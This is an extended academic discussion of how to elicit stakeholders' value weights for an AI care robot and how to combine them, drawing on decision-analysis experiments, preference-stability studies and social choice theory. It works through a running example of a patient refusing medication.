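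These preferences violate *continuity*, a standard axiom of expected utility. Suppose an undisturbed nap is better than a needless call to the nurse, and the call is better than death. Continuity requires some gamble between the nap and death to be exactly as good as the call. Under Safety First, any gamble with a chance of death is worse than the call, while a certain nap is better, so no gamble is exactly as good. A single number per outcome cannot represent these preferences, so Shakerinava and colleagues use two. A safe outcome gets 0 and its ordinary value, and the disaster gets −1 and 0. The agent averages each number over the possible outcomes, compares the first averages, and uses the second to break ties.

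Almost every option carries some chance of disaster, so the rule seldom forbids anything outright. It picks the option with the lowest chance, however badly that option does on other values. If staying silent about a refused vitamin carried a two-in-a-billion risk of disaster and messaging the nurse carried a one-in-a-billion risk, the robot would always send the message. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that strict rankings suit only objectives that cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

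The usual alternative is a limit on risk, which brings back some of the problems of thresholds. Suppose 10,000 robots each make 100 decisions a day, and every decision involves a one-in-a-million chance that a patient needs help. If the robots ignore chances that small and the estimates are right, about one patient a day will go without help, although no robot has exceeded its limit.

A limit on average risk can also make a random choice the best one. Suppose the chance of serious harm is 3 percent for silence, 2 percent for waiting and 1 percent for telling the nurse at once, and the limit is 2 percent. Tossing a coin between silence and telling the nurse at once meets the limit and gives an average autonomy score of 0.6, while waiting gives 0.5. A robot that maximizes autonomy within the limit would therefore toss the coin. A strict ranking never requires a random choice in the finite problems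 that Shakerinava and colleagues study.

A designer can avoid the coin toss by applying the limit to each option separately. To keep small risks from accumulating, the designer also needs to limit the total risk, for example across all robots over a year. Risks below the limit still need a weight or a penalty, or the robot would accept a risk just under the limit for a trivial gain in privacy.

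## Getting the numbers from people

A real clinic would have to get the weights for its robot from the patient, the daughter and its own staff, and how it asks them can change what the robot does.

### Questions for the patient

One option is a standard value questionnaire, such as the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which measures Schwartz's 19 refined values with 57 short portraits, three for each value. A typical portrait describes someone who thinks it is important to make their own decisions about their life. The patient rates how similar this person is to them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Some people agree with nearly everything, so researchers subtract each person's average over all 57 answers from their score for each value. If the patient's overall average is 4.5 and their average for the independence portraits is 5.5, their centred score for that value is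 +1.0.

Many centred scores are negative, so they cannot be used directly as weights. A designer who adds 2 to scores of +1, 0 and −1 and divides by the total gets weights of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. Adding 4 instead gives 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25, and the patient's answers give no reason to prefer either constant. The questionnaire also has no portraits about privacy.

*Direct importance rating* is quicker. The interviewer asks the person to divide 100 points between safety, autonomy and privacy according to how important they are to that person. This leaves out how much of each is at stake. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) gives the example of a job seeker whose most important goal is a high salary, but who would not take an otherwise worse job for 10 Finnish marks more.

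*Swing weighting* asks patients to take into account what is at stake for each value. The interviewer might say: "Imagine the worst outcome on all three values. The missed dose endangers your life, the robot ignores your refusal, and everyone you know hears about it. You can fix one of these. Which do you choose?" That improvement gets 100 points, and the patient rates the others against it. If autonomy gets 100, privacy 60 and safety 40, dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Many patients who gave autonomy the most points in a direct rating would probably put safety first here. A related method, SMART, gives 10 points to the least important improvement and more to the others.

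In a *trade-off question*, the interviewer describes two robots. One always respects a refusal but has a safety score of 0.2. The other has a safety score of 1.0 but sometimes overrides the patient. The interviewer asks how often the second robot could do this before the patient had no preference between the two. If the answer corresponds to an autonomy score of 0.68, a gain of 0.8 in safety makes up for a loss of 0.32 in autonomy, so autonomy has 2.5 times the weight of safety. A second question, about privacy, is enough to calculate all three weights. Patients don't think in scores, however, so the interviewer needs a concrete description of every level.

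In the *analytic hierarchy process* (AHP), the patient compares two dimensions at a time: "Which is more important to you, autonomy or privacy, and how much more?" The answers run from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose the patient rates autonomy 2 against privacy, privacy 2 against safety, and autonomy 3 against safety. The first two answers imply 4 for the third, so the three are slightly inconsistent. The usual calculation gives compromise weights of 0.54 for autonomy, 0.30 for privacy and 0.16 for safety.

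A program can also infer weights from choices, for example by asking the patient which of two robots they would rather have. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, makes a choice more likely the further one option's total V exceeds the other's:

P(*a* chosen over *b*) = e^V(*a*) / (e^V(*a*) + e^V(*b*))

The program searches for the weights that make the observed choices most likely. A single choice provides little information about them. For example, if the patient prefers telling no one to telling the nurse at once, this suggests only that safety has less than half of the weight. Choices between the three options in the running example can't separate the weight of autonomy from that of privacy, because each option has the same score on both.

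*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that texts are another source. A patient asked "What happened the last time you refused a dose?" might complain that their daughter found out, and a program could classify this as a concern about privacy. But how often people mention a value doesn't show what they would give up for it.

### How much the method changes the answer

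*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) reports two experiments on whether people adjust their weights when the range of possible outcomes changes. Participants did not adjust them when they rated importance directly, and adjusted them too little when they answered swing and trade-off questions. In the earlier vitamin example, the clinic's weight for safety should fall from 0.70 to about 0.23. A clinic that rated importance directly would probably still give 0.70, and the robot would report a missed vitamin.

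In *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997) had 407 people, mostly students, weight the same attributes with five methods. Each participant named three jobs they might take and two to five attributes that mattered to them, such as salary. For the AHP, some used the standard scale and others used a "balanced" one, which assigns smaller numbers to most of the same words. The first two columns below give average ratios between the weights, and the last gives the top weight that these averages imply for someone with three attributes.

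| Method | Most important to second | Largest to smallest, three attributes | Implied top weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing | 1.2–1.5 | 2.8 | 0.48 |
| Direct rating | 1.3–1.6 | 3.1 | 0.49 |
| Trade-off | 1.4–1.6 | 2.8 | 0.49 |
| SMART | 1.5–1.8 | 5.5 | 0.55 |
| AHP, balanced scale | 2.2–2.4 | 3.5–3.6 | 0.58 |
| AHP, standard scale | 3.8–3.9 | 6.0–6.2 | 0.70 |

In the running example, the robot's choice changes at a safety weight of 0.5. If a stakeholder puts safety first and answers like this average participant, the robot would keep the refusal secret using weights from a swing interview, but tell the nurse using weights from a standard AHP interview.

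All five methods picked the same best job for 69 percent of participants. For the rest, the best job depended on the method. Participants were about equally satisfied with the results of every method, so asking people whether a result looks right may not reveal which method to trust.

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen trace the differences mainly to people's habits with numbers. With the swing method, 62 percent of participants used only multiples of ten, as did 44 percent with SMART. Pöyhönen describes someone who rates four attributes 10, 20, 40 and 70 with SMART but 70, 80, 90 and 100 with swing. The order is the same, but the top attribute's weight is 0.50 with SMART and 0.29 with swing. With the AHP, people chose "strongly more important" about equally often whether it stood for a ratio of 5 or 2.33. People seem to use the numbers mostly to express an order, but a weighted sum uses them as exact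 exchange rates.

Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991), in *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, had 200 people weight attributes of possible nuclear waste sites. They compared ratio, swing and trade-off questions with "pricing out", in which people state how much money a change in an attribute is worth. Trade-off answers were the least consistent with one another. Pricing out disagreed most with the other methods but came closest to the weights of managers at the US Department of Energy. Comparing weights with those of officials helps check whether the public and officials would make the same decision, but a patient's profile has no comparable outside standard, because nobody else's weights are the right answer for that patient.

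### More detail, more weight

Designers often arrange dimensions in a *value tree*, with broad headings that branch into narrower ones. As an earlier section showed, equal weights give more influence to a value that a framework divides into several parts. Much the same happens when people choose the weights themselves. *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988) found that people gave a branch more weight when it was shown in more detail.

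Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested whether training prevents this. They asked students and local residents about the regulation of a lake and river system. Most students avoided the bias, but nearly all the residents increased a branch's weight in proportion to its number of parts. If a patient with the same bias gave safety, autonomy and privacy a third each, splitting privacy into "what the nurse learns" and "what my family learns" would raise its share to half. The residents' result is more worrying because they resemble a care robot's users more than the students do.

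The effect also occurs outside experiments. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, examined 61 real decisions about energy and the environment and concluded that the structure of the tree can substantially influence the weights. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, suggest that people start with equal weights in each branch and then adjust them too little. They built a model to correct for this, but Marttunen and colleagues found no tendency towards equal weights in their 61 cases.

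A standard correction could also distort some people's profiles. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, showed that averages over many people do not describe individuals. In a later experiment that Pöyhönen summarizes, splitting an attribute lowered its weight for some participants and raised it for others. Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen (2001), in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, report that restructuring a tree can change which attribute ranks higher.

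Asking people only for a ranking does not stop a dimension from gaining weight when it is split. A method called SMARTER turns ranks into fixed weights, which for three dimensions are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. Suppose the patient ranks safety last, and the designer then splits it into "harm" and "missed benefit", which the patient ranks third and fourth. The weights for four dimensions are 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06, so safety gets 0.21 in total, almost twice the original 0.11, although the patient has been consistent. A simple precaution, which Marttunen and colleagues found in several applications, is to hide the subdivisions until people have weighted the main headings.

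### Learning from cases that ethicists agree on

The Andersons work from cases with an agreed answer instead of asking anyone how important a duty is. The procedure on their site, Machine Ethics, is to collect these cases, identify the relevant features and duties, derive a principle that balances the duties, and build the principle into a machine.

Their program MedEthEx dealt with a health worker who must either accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The Andersons rated how strongly each action satisfied or violated each duty, from +2 to −2. The program then used inductive logic programming, a method that learns logical conditions from examples, to find a principle that fitted the agreed verdicts. The principle was that the worker should challenge the refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or severely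 reduce the patient's benefit.

This principle is a set of conditions, not a weighted sum. If a refusal is fully autonomous, the worker accepts it however great the harm. Each duty has so few levels that a designer could imitate the principle with carefully chosen weights, but a doctor can read and dispute the conditions more easily. The method doesn't solve the problem of grounding, because someone still has to decide whether a particular refusal is "fully autonomous".

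*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* objects that this approach assumes all stakeholders have the same preferences, so it cannot represent the difference between the patient and the daughter.

### Learning groundings and weights together

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues tried to infer different people's weights from real choices. They used an existing Swiss dataset in which 388 train travellers had each made nine choices between two routes. They assumed that three values were involved: saving time, saving money, and comfort, which meant fewer changes and shorter gaps between trains.

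A single set of weights, with almost all the weight on comfort, matched 80.7 percent of the choices, while separate weights for three groups matched 84.5 percent. Roughly 262 travellers cared mostly about comfort, 88 mostly about time and 38 mostly about cost.

These weights may not describe the travellers' values well. When one route had fewer changes but longer gaps than another, the program could rate either one as more comfortable. This trade-off arose in 28 percent of the choices, and the researchers suspect that the program rated comfort in whatever way best fit the data, which would inflate the weight on comfort. Business travellers made up 23 percent of the group that favoured time, but only 9 percent of the whole sample. Their employers may have been paying, in which case the low weight on cost comes from their situation and would be wrong for the same people on holiday.

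The 2026 method of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues extends this to sequences of actions. It works as follows:

1. Each person compares pairs of behaviours, both overall and on each value separately ("Which of these was safer?").
2. The program trains a neural network for each value to reproduce the separate comparisons. These networks are the shared grounding.
3. It assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their overall comparisons, then adjusts the weights and the grounding to fit better, giving priority to the grounding. It repeats this step many times.
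4. It learns how to act for each group, shows people examples of the resulting behaviour, and uses their new comparisons to improve the model.

The fourth step matters because a model can fit old comparisons well and still produce bad behaviour. An earlier version without this step matched 91.5 percent of the overall preferences in one test, but a robot trained on the result performed its task badly.

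Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulated worlds. In one, firefighters balance professional practice against getting to people in danger. In the other, a car balances reaching its destination against safety and comfort.

| | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | 15 | 28 |
| Different sets of weights among them | 5 | 14 |
| Groups the method found | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
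| Overall preferences matched | 96.8% | 90.8% |
| Same, for the best rival method | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| Comparisons on single values matched | 95–97% | 75–89% |

The lowest figure, 75 percent, is for comfort in the car. This means the program's measure of comfort was wrong in about a quarter of the comparisons, so even a perfectly accurate weight on it would partly reward the wrong behaviour.

Both societies were synthetic. The researchers gave all the simulated people the same grounding and made each judge by a weighted sum, so the tests show that the method can recover this structure when it exists, but not whether real people have it. The method also needs many answers. Each simulated firefighter supplied 300 comparisons for training, and each simulated driver supplied 400, before the program began asking further questions. Few patients would answer that many, and the researchers want to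 reduce the number of questions before anyone uses the method in practice.

### Whether there is a stable weight to find

All these methods assume that the person would give much the same answers next week. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this by asking people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as years of life they would gain and time on the waiting list. Participants answered 60 questions per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session, in a different layout each time.

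When nearly everyone favoured the same patient, people almost never changed their answer. On the controversial questions, they departed from their usual answer 10 to 18 percent of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study answered all six repeated questions consistently. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the changes, because people took longer when they departed from their usual answer. Boerstler and colleagues also cite a study of dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in which 8 to 20 percent of participants switched sides.

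Much of this instability may be harmless for a profile, because people changed their answers most often when their fitted weights gave the two patients almost equal scores. In those cases, either choice was almost equally good by their own standards.

But the fitted weights also varied between sessions. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 83 percent of pairs on average, compared with 78 percent for models of two different people. For simulated participants who followed one fixed rule throughout, agreement was only 89 percent, so part of the disagreement comes from fitting a model to just 60 answers. Even so, a profile from one session would describe the person it came from only slightly better than a stranger's profile would.

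In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 404 people who completed at least three sessions, and found that participants changed their answers 6 to 20 percent of the time. Models of the same person agreed slightly less as the time between sessions increased. Some people relied on fewer features as the study went on, while the least stable continued to use many and kept changing how much weight they gave each one. One type of model, trained separately for each participant, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. A system built on such models would serve some stakeholders much worse than others.

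These participants were laypeople deciding about strangers. A patient's views may be steadier than theirs if the patient has refused the same medicine for years, or less steady if the patient is in pain or frightened.

People's stated values can also differ from their choices. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen describe a 1982 experiment by Schoemaker and Waid that compared several methods, including one that derives weights statistically. People spread their weights most evenly when they stated them directly. Marttunen and colleagues also cite evidence that people give more weight to social and environmental goals than to economic ones, especially when the consequences are unclear. This may be because social and environmental goals sound more respectable. "Privacy" and "autonomy" sound respectable too, so an interviewer who names them without describing the consequences may get inflated weights.

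### Helping people form a view

Defenders of elicitation can accept these findings and reply that its purpose is to help people work out what they think. Keswani and colleagues point to research suggesting that people form preferences partly while choosing, often starting with many considerations and then simplifying. On this view, if someone comes to rely on fewer features, their later answers may be the better ones. But fatigue could produce the same pattern, and no one can tell from the choices alone which explanation is right, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

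Pöyhönen likewise argues that people should see and question the results while giving their weights, with an analyst's guidance. In her preliminary experiments, people who understood the method better showed less bias. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because the experiments were small and training failed among the lake residents.

I think the reply is strongest when the interviewer shows patients what the robot would do with their weights. With the patient's current weights, the robot would keep a missed dose secret even if it were life-threatening. The patient may confirm this, give safety more weight, or ask for a veto in emergencies. Any of these answers is a better guide than the original 0.20, because it concerns an action the patient can picture. But an interviewer who shows only dangerous cases will push patients towards safety, so the clinic should record which examples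 each patient saw.

The interviewer can also accept a range instead of an exact number. In *preference programming*, which Pöyhönen describes, people give an interval for each weight and narrow it only until one option comes out ahead. The weightings that remain are the person's *admissible weights*. If the patient gives safety a weight between 0.10 and 0.40, the robot keeps the refusal secret at every weight in that range, and the interview can stop. If the daughter says between 0.45 and 0.65, her range includes the tipping point of 0.5. If further questions don't narrow it, her profile doesn't determine what the robot should do, and a single figure of 0.55 would have hidden this.

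## Combining the profiles of several stakeholders

The reminder robot can respond to the refused dose in only one way, although the patient, the clinic and the daughter want different things. Three reasonable ways of combining their profiles lead to three different actions:

| Rule | Result | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average the three profiles | A 0.61, B 0.59, C 0.50 | A: tell no one |
| Let the majority decide | The clinic and the daughter prefer B | B: notify at once |
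| Make the least satisfied stakeholder as satisfied as possible | Lowest totals: A 0.44, B 0.36, C 0.50 | C: wait an hour |

The average profile gives safety a weight of 0.48, autonomy 0.32 and privacy 0.20. It favours silence because the patient's total is 0.48 higher for A than for B, while the clinic and the daughter favour B by only 0.32 and 0.08. These margins do not affect a vote. The third rule depends only on the stakeholder who does worst under each option. That is the clinic if the robot tells no one and the patient if it tells the nurse at once. If the robot waits, everyone scores 0.50.

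Waiting (C) can win only because the third rule uses the stakeholders' totals. As an earlier section showed, no set of weights selects C, so a designer who merges the profiles into one and then computes a weighted sum rules out this compromise.

### From the median to the midpoint

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, put a whole family of merging rules on one scale, using a technique called *ℓp regression*. For each dimension, the program looks for the merged weight *x* that makes this sum as small as possible:

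Σ |*w*ᵢ − *x*|^*p*

Here *w*ᵢ is stakeholder *i*'s weight on the dimension, and the designer chooses a *p* of at least 1. If *p* is 1, the best *x* is the median of the weights, and if *p* is 2, it is the mean. As *p* grows, the largest gap makes up more of the sum, and *x* approaches the midpoint between the highest and lowest weights. The designer can also multiply each term by a number for that stakeholder's influence.

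| *p* | Safety | Autonomy | Privacy | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.56 | **0.64** |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.20 | **0.61** | 0.59 |
| ∞ | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | **0.64** | 0.56 |

With *p* = 1, the merged profile is the daughter's. The robot's choice changes from B to A when *p* is about 1.7, and it is hard to see a moral reason for preferring 1.6 to 1.8.

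Lera-Leri and colleagues follow earlier work in calling *p* = 1 utilitarian and *p* = ∞ egalitarian, but both names can mislead. Utilitarians usually want the greatest total satisfaction. The mean achieves this when each person's satisfaction is a weighted sum, because an option's score under the average profile then equals the average of everyone's scores (*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, 2026). The three stakeholders' scores add up to 1.84 for A and 1.76 for B, yet the "utilitarian" setting picks B. The "egalitarian" setting limits how far the merged weights can be from anyone's own weights. It picks A, which leaves the clinic at 0.44, although waiting would leave nobody below 0.50.

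The 2022 paper tried the method on survey data from 34 European countries, using two values, religiosity and permissiveness. A country's preference for religiosity was the share of its citizens who called religion important in their lives. The merged preference is shown below, where anything above 0.5 favours religiosity. The figures for *p* = 2 and *p* = 3 come from a follow-up paper, *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024).

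| *p* | Every country counts equally | Countries count by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

When countries are weighted by population, the preferred value changes between *p* = 2 and *p* = 3. At *p* = ∞, population no longer matters. The result, 0.58, is the midpoint between Georgia (0.94) and Czechia (0.22), so two countries with about 2 percent of the population determine the result for all 34. The researchers present the study only as an illustration of the method, which is appropriate because the share of people who find religion important is a crude measure of a country's values.

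Another weakness of the *p* = ∞ setting is that it can allow more than one answer. The rule minimizes only the single largest disagreement, which in these data concerns adoption by homosexual couples, so the other merged figures can vary within wide limits without changing that maximum. On a scale from −1 to 1, non-religious Europeans' merged judgement of divorce is 0.234 in the first paper and 0.159 in the second, apparently from the same data, and both can be correct.

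The 2024 paper also combines the rankings of a larger group, 795 residents of a Dutch municipality. Researchers had estimated how each person ranked five values from a Participatory Value Evaluation, in which residents divided 100 points among six energy policies and explained their choices. For every *p* from 2 to 10 that the paper reports, cost-effectiveness came first, nature and landscape second, and the other three values tied. At *p* = ∞, all five values tied in the middle, presumably because each had been ranked first by someone and last by someone else.

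Lera-Leri and colleagues also merged the residents' groundings, meaning their views on which values each policy serves. At *p* = 1, no policy served any value, because no link had majority support; the strongest, between leadership and letting the municipality take charge, had 45 percent. At *p* = ∞, every policy served every value to a degree of 0.5. Only the mean, the third setting they report for groundings, preserved any useful information.

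Merging each weight separately can fail in small groups too. If three stakeholders each put all their weight on a different dimension, the median of every weight is 0, so the merged profile is empty.

A designer who doesn't want to commit to one *p* can combine several. *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus* (2024) does this with a scheme that balances the settings of *p*, because earlier methods were heavily biased towards *p* = 1. The designer then has to justify how the settings are balanced rather than the choice of a single *p*.

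### What an average takes for granted

The average favoured silence because the patient's margin of 0.48 exceeded the other two margins combined. But nobody measured how strongly the patient feels about the outcome. The margin follows from the conventions that scores run from 0 to 1 and weights add up to 1. Together, these imply that the step from the worst possible outcome to the best matters equally to every stakeholder. This is doubtful when one stakeholder lives with the result and another is an organisation.

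Other conventions are just as defensible. The heart transplant paper scales each person's weights so that their squares add up to 1, and it notes that averaging requires some common scale. Using its scale here would lower the merged safety weight slightly, from 0.48 to 0.47. A bigger change comes from giving each stakeholder's favourite option 1 and their least favourite 0:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
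| Patient | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Clinic | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Daughter | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Sum | 1.43 | **2.00** | 0.48 |

Now the robot tells the nurse at once. The daughter, who barely preferred B before, counts as much as the patient. Both tables represent each person's ranking correctly, but they use different scales to compare one person's satisfaction with another's, and the profiles contain no information that could show which scale is right.

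Multiplying the stakeholders' totals, instead of adding them, removes part of the problem. Doubling all of one person's totals doubles every product, so the winner stays the same. This rule, called the *Nash product*, gives 0.207 for A, 0.175 for B and 0.125 for C with the original totals. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) suggests that people find the Nash product more intuitive than the sum. It also reports that, in existing datasets, the two rules disagree in 1,521 of 98,694 cases from a collection of everyday value conflicts and in 89 of 12,600 from the Moral Machine experiment.

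The choice between them may therefore seldom matter in practice. However, the Nash product still requires zero to mean the same thing for everyone. In the rescaled table, each option is somebody's least favourite, so all three products are 0 and the rule leaves them tied.

Averaging weights also assumes that everyone shares one grounding. Suppose the clinic and the daughter give B a privacy score of 0.8 instead of 0.2, because they think that telling a nurse, who must keep medical secrets, hardly affects privacy. If each stakeholder uses their own scores, B's average total rises to 0.65, and B beats A. But A still wins if the designer averages only the weights and keeps the patient's scores.

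Lera-Leri and colleagues avoid this error by merging the groundings first and then the weights. With *p* = 2, their procedure gives B a privacy score of 0.6 and a total of 0.67. The total is slightly higher than 0.65 because the patient both cares most about privacy and thinks B harms it most, and merging the groundings and weights separately loses that connection.

### Arrow's theorem and the use of numbers

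The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that combining rankings has limits of a more general kind. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, name the three conditions he considered:

- **Pareto principle:** if everyone ranks one option above another, the group does too.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of two options depends only on how each member ranks those two.
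- **Non-dictatorship:** no member's ranking always becomes the group's.

With three or more options, no rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking meets all three conditions. Majority voting fails because its results can go in a circle. Suppose the clinic replaces its weights with a rule from the previous section, under which safety must reach 0.4 and autonomy then decides. It now ranks waiting first, telling the nurse at once second and silence last. By two votes to one, silence then beats waiting (patient and daughter), waiting beats telling the nurse at once (patient and clinic), and telling the nurse at once beats silence (clinic and daughter).

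This cannot happen while all three stakeholders use weighted sums with the original scores, because a circle among three voters requires each option to be somebody's first choice, and waiting does not rank first under any set of weights.

Few designers would give up the Pareto principle or accept a dictator, so independence is the condition they are most likely to relax. An average of totals meets all three conditions because it uses the size of each preference as well as its direction. But the numbers help only if they are comparable between people. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that without such comparisons, Arrow's impossibility result still holds even when everyone supplies numbers.

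Rescaling breaks independence, because an option that nobody wants can change the result, as it did in the vitamin example. If a fourth option scores 0 on every dimension, A beats B by 2.45 to 2.43 after rescaling, although nobody's opinion of A or B has changed.

### Arguing instead of averaging

Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, treat stakeholders as sources of arguments instead of numbers. They named their design, later called the Jiminy advisor, after the cricket who serves as Pinocchio's conscience. In their example, a smart home detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room. It can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. The stakeholders are the family, the manufacturer and the legal system, and the program builds these arguments from their rules and the facts:

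- **The parents:** smoking is bad behaviour, so the house should tell them, and once they know, it should not call the police.
- **The manufacturer:** the house should protect its customers' privacy unless the law requires a report.
- **The law:** smoking by a minor is illegal, so the house should alert the police.
- **The child:** if the smoking is medical, nobody can infer that it is illegal.
- **The house:** an observation indicates that the smoking is recreational.

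The program records which arguments attack which others and looks for the largest sets of arguments that can be accepted together. The observation defeats the child's argument, which leaves one set with the law's argument for calling the police and another with the parents' and manufacturer's arguments against it. To choose between them, the program compares the values each set serves, using a ranking that puts legality first. One way of comparing the sets favors calling the police, while another produces a tie.

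A program that compares arguments can take account of reasons that an average cannot. If the smoking were medical, the child's argument would defeat the case for calling the police. The patient in the running example might say that the last dose caused vomiting, which would challenge the clinic's assumption that missing a dose is dangerous. The program can also explain a decision by listing the arguments that survived and what defeated the others.

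However, the final step needs a single ranking of values for the whole system, and stakeholders are likely to disagree about that ranking. Liao and colleagues say they do not want the law always to come before the manufacturer's image. But if legality is ranked highest, the comparison that leads the system to call the police will always favour a set that serves legality over one that does not.

### Robots that negotiate

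In RobEthiChor, a system by Memon, Filippone and colleagues (2025), each user has their own profile and robot, and the robots negotiate when they need the same thing. The graded statements and step-by-step offers resemble those of the shopping-mall robot described earlier, but each offer goes to another user's robot. In the main example, two robots are pushing wheelchairs through an airport and reach a lift that holds only one. One robot is pushing Alice, who has an injured leg, and the other is pushing Bob, who is elderly and whose flight is about to board.

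Alice's profile gives 2 to elderly people and 3 to injured people. Alice is injured, so her robot refuses when Bob's robot discloses only that he is elderly. Bob's robot then adds that he is about to miss his flight. Alice's profile gives 5 to emergencies, so under her profile Bob's request now scores 7 and her own scores 3, and her robot gives way. If neither robot gives way, they follow a fixed rule, as in the shopping mall.

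Memon and colleagues tested this on two real TurtleBot 4 robots, with ten invented users whose profiles covered 17 statements. They ran all 45 pairs of users four times in an airport setting and four times in a hospital setting:

| | Airport | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 180 | 180 |
| Runs that ended in agreement | 140 (77.8%) | 132 (73.3%) |
| Runs without agreement | 40 (22.2%) | 48 (26.7%) |

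Each pair had the same outcome in all four runs in a given setting, so the figures amount to 35 and 33 agreements among 45 pairs. All outcomes matched those the researchers had worked out by hand from the profiles. For 16 pairs, the outcome differed between the airport and the hospital. A negotiation took 0.67 seconds on average and at most 1.07 seconds. In a stress test with 100 statements and 100 personal conditions per user, it took 11.5 seconds on the robots' own computers, mainly because the robots disclose one condition at a time over the network.

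The method avoids comparing Alice's satisfaction with Bob's, because each robot judges both requests by its own user's grades. But it favours selfish profiles, since someone who gives high grades only to their own conditions will rarely give way, while a considerate user often will. Users also disclose health information to each other's robots, although only as much as each round requires. The design settles who goes first, which is a simpler question than whether a nurse should hear about a refused medicine.

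In *Fair Agents*, Forster, Müllner and colleagues (2026) propose giving each stakeholder a language-model agent and combining the agents' ranked lists with a voting rule, rather than having the agents negotiate in ordinary language. They cite evidence that such agents conform to one another, that the first to speak has an advantage, and that articulate agents dominate. They also report a comparison by Uchoa and colleagues in which mediation by a language model could favour marginalized groups, while voting-style aggregation tended to maximize overall benefit. That comparison used only one aggregation rule, so it is weak evidence about voting in general.

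Sometimes stakeholders do not need a single answer. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) computes a separate agreement for each group of like-minded people instead of one consensus for everybody. A clinic with 500 patients could offer a few such profiles, perhaps learned from data as described earlier, so that patients who value caution and patients who value privacy do not get an average that suits neither group. This does not help within one home, where the system has to make one decision about whether to tell the nurse about the dose.

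### Three operations that look alike

All of these methods combine people's views, but a profile combines other things as well. Baum and Slavkovik distinguish three operations:

- **Value aggregation** combines considerations such as safety and privacy into an overall judgement of an option.
- **Social aggregation** combines the judgements or preferences of several people.
- **Uncertainty aggregation** combines judgements across possible situations or moral theories, according to how probable each one is.

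A weighted sum can perform all three, so a 0.5 in a computer file might be an importance, a share of influence or a probability. The operations follow different principles, however. Baum and Slavkovik require value aggregation to rate an option higher whenever it gains another morally good feature. People are different: a fourth stakeholder who mildly likes an option may lower its average support. (On a scale that ends at 1, even the requirement for features needs weakening, since an option already at 1 cannot rise.)

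Averaging the three stakeholders' weights produces a compromise between them, and treating it as an estimate leads to bad reasoning. The patient gives autonomy a weight of 0.50 and the clinic gives it 0.20 because they want different things. If the three stakeholders were instead imperfectly estimating the same fact, their average safety weight of 0.48 might be the best guess at how much safety matters.

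Many designers turn to social aggregation because they don't want to take sides in moral philosophy. Baum and Slavkovik argue that this only moves the moral commitments elsewhere. Someone still has to decide who counts (discussed in a later section), how to record and weigh their answers, and which rule to apply. The three rules at the start of this section support this argument, because each takes all three stakeholders into account and the choice of rule alone determines what the robot does.

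Vincent Conitzer and colleagues are more optimistic. In a 2024 position paper, they argue that social choice theory should guide AI alignment. Systems trained on many people's feedback already combine preferences, often by a rule that nobody consciously chose. With the theory, designers can at least learn how each rule behaves. According to Baum and Slavkovik, Conitzer's group stresses three properties. Under *independence of clones*, adding a near-copy of an option should not change the result. A simple vote violates this if the clinic votes for phoning the nurse and the daughter for texting her, because the two similar options split the vote and silence ties with both. *Strategy-proofness* means nobody gains by lying, and *anonymity* means it makes no difference who holds which view.

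The two positions are closer than they sound, because Baum and Slavkovik don't reject social aggregation and call the first two properties relatively uncontroversial. But they question anonymity, because who someone is can matter morally. In the running example, the refusal concerns the patient's own body, so swapping the patient's profile with the daughter's should arguably change the result.

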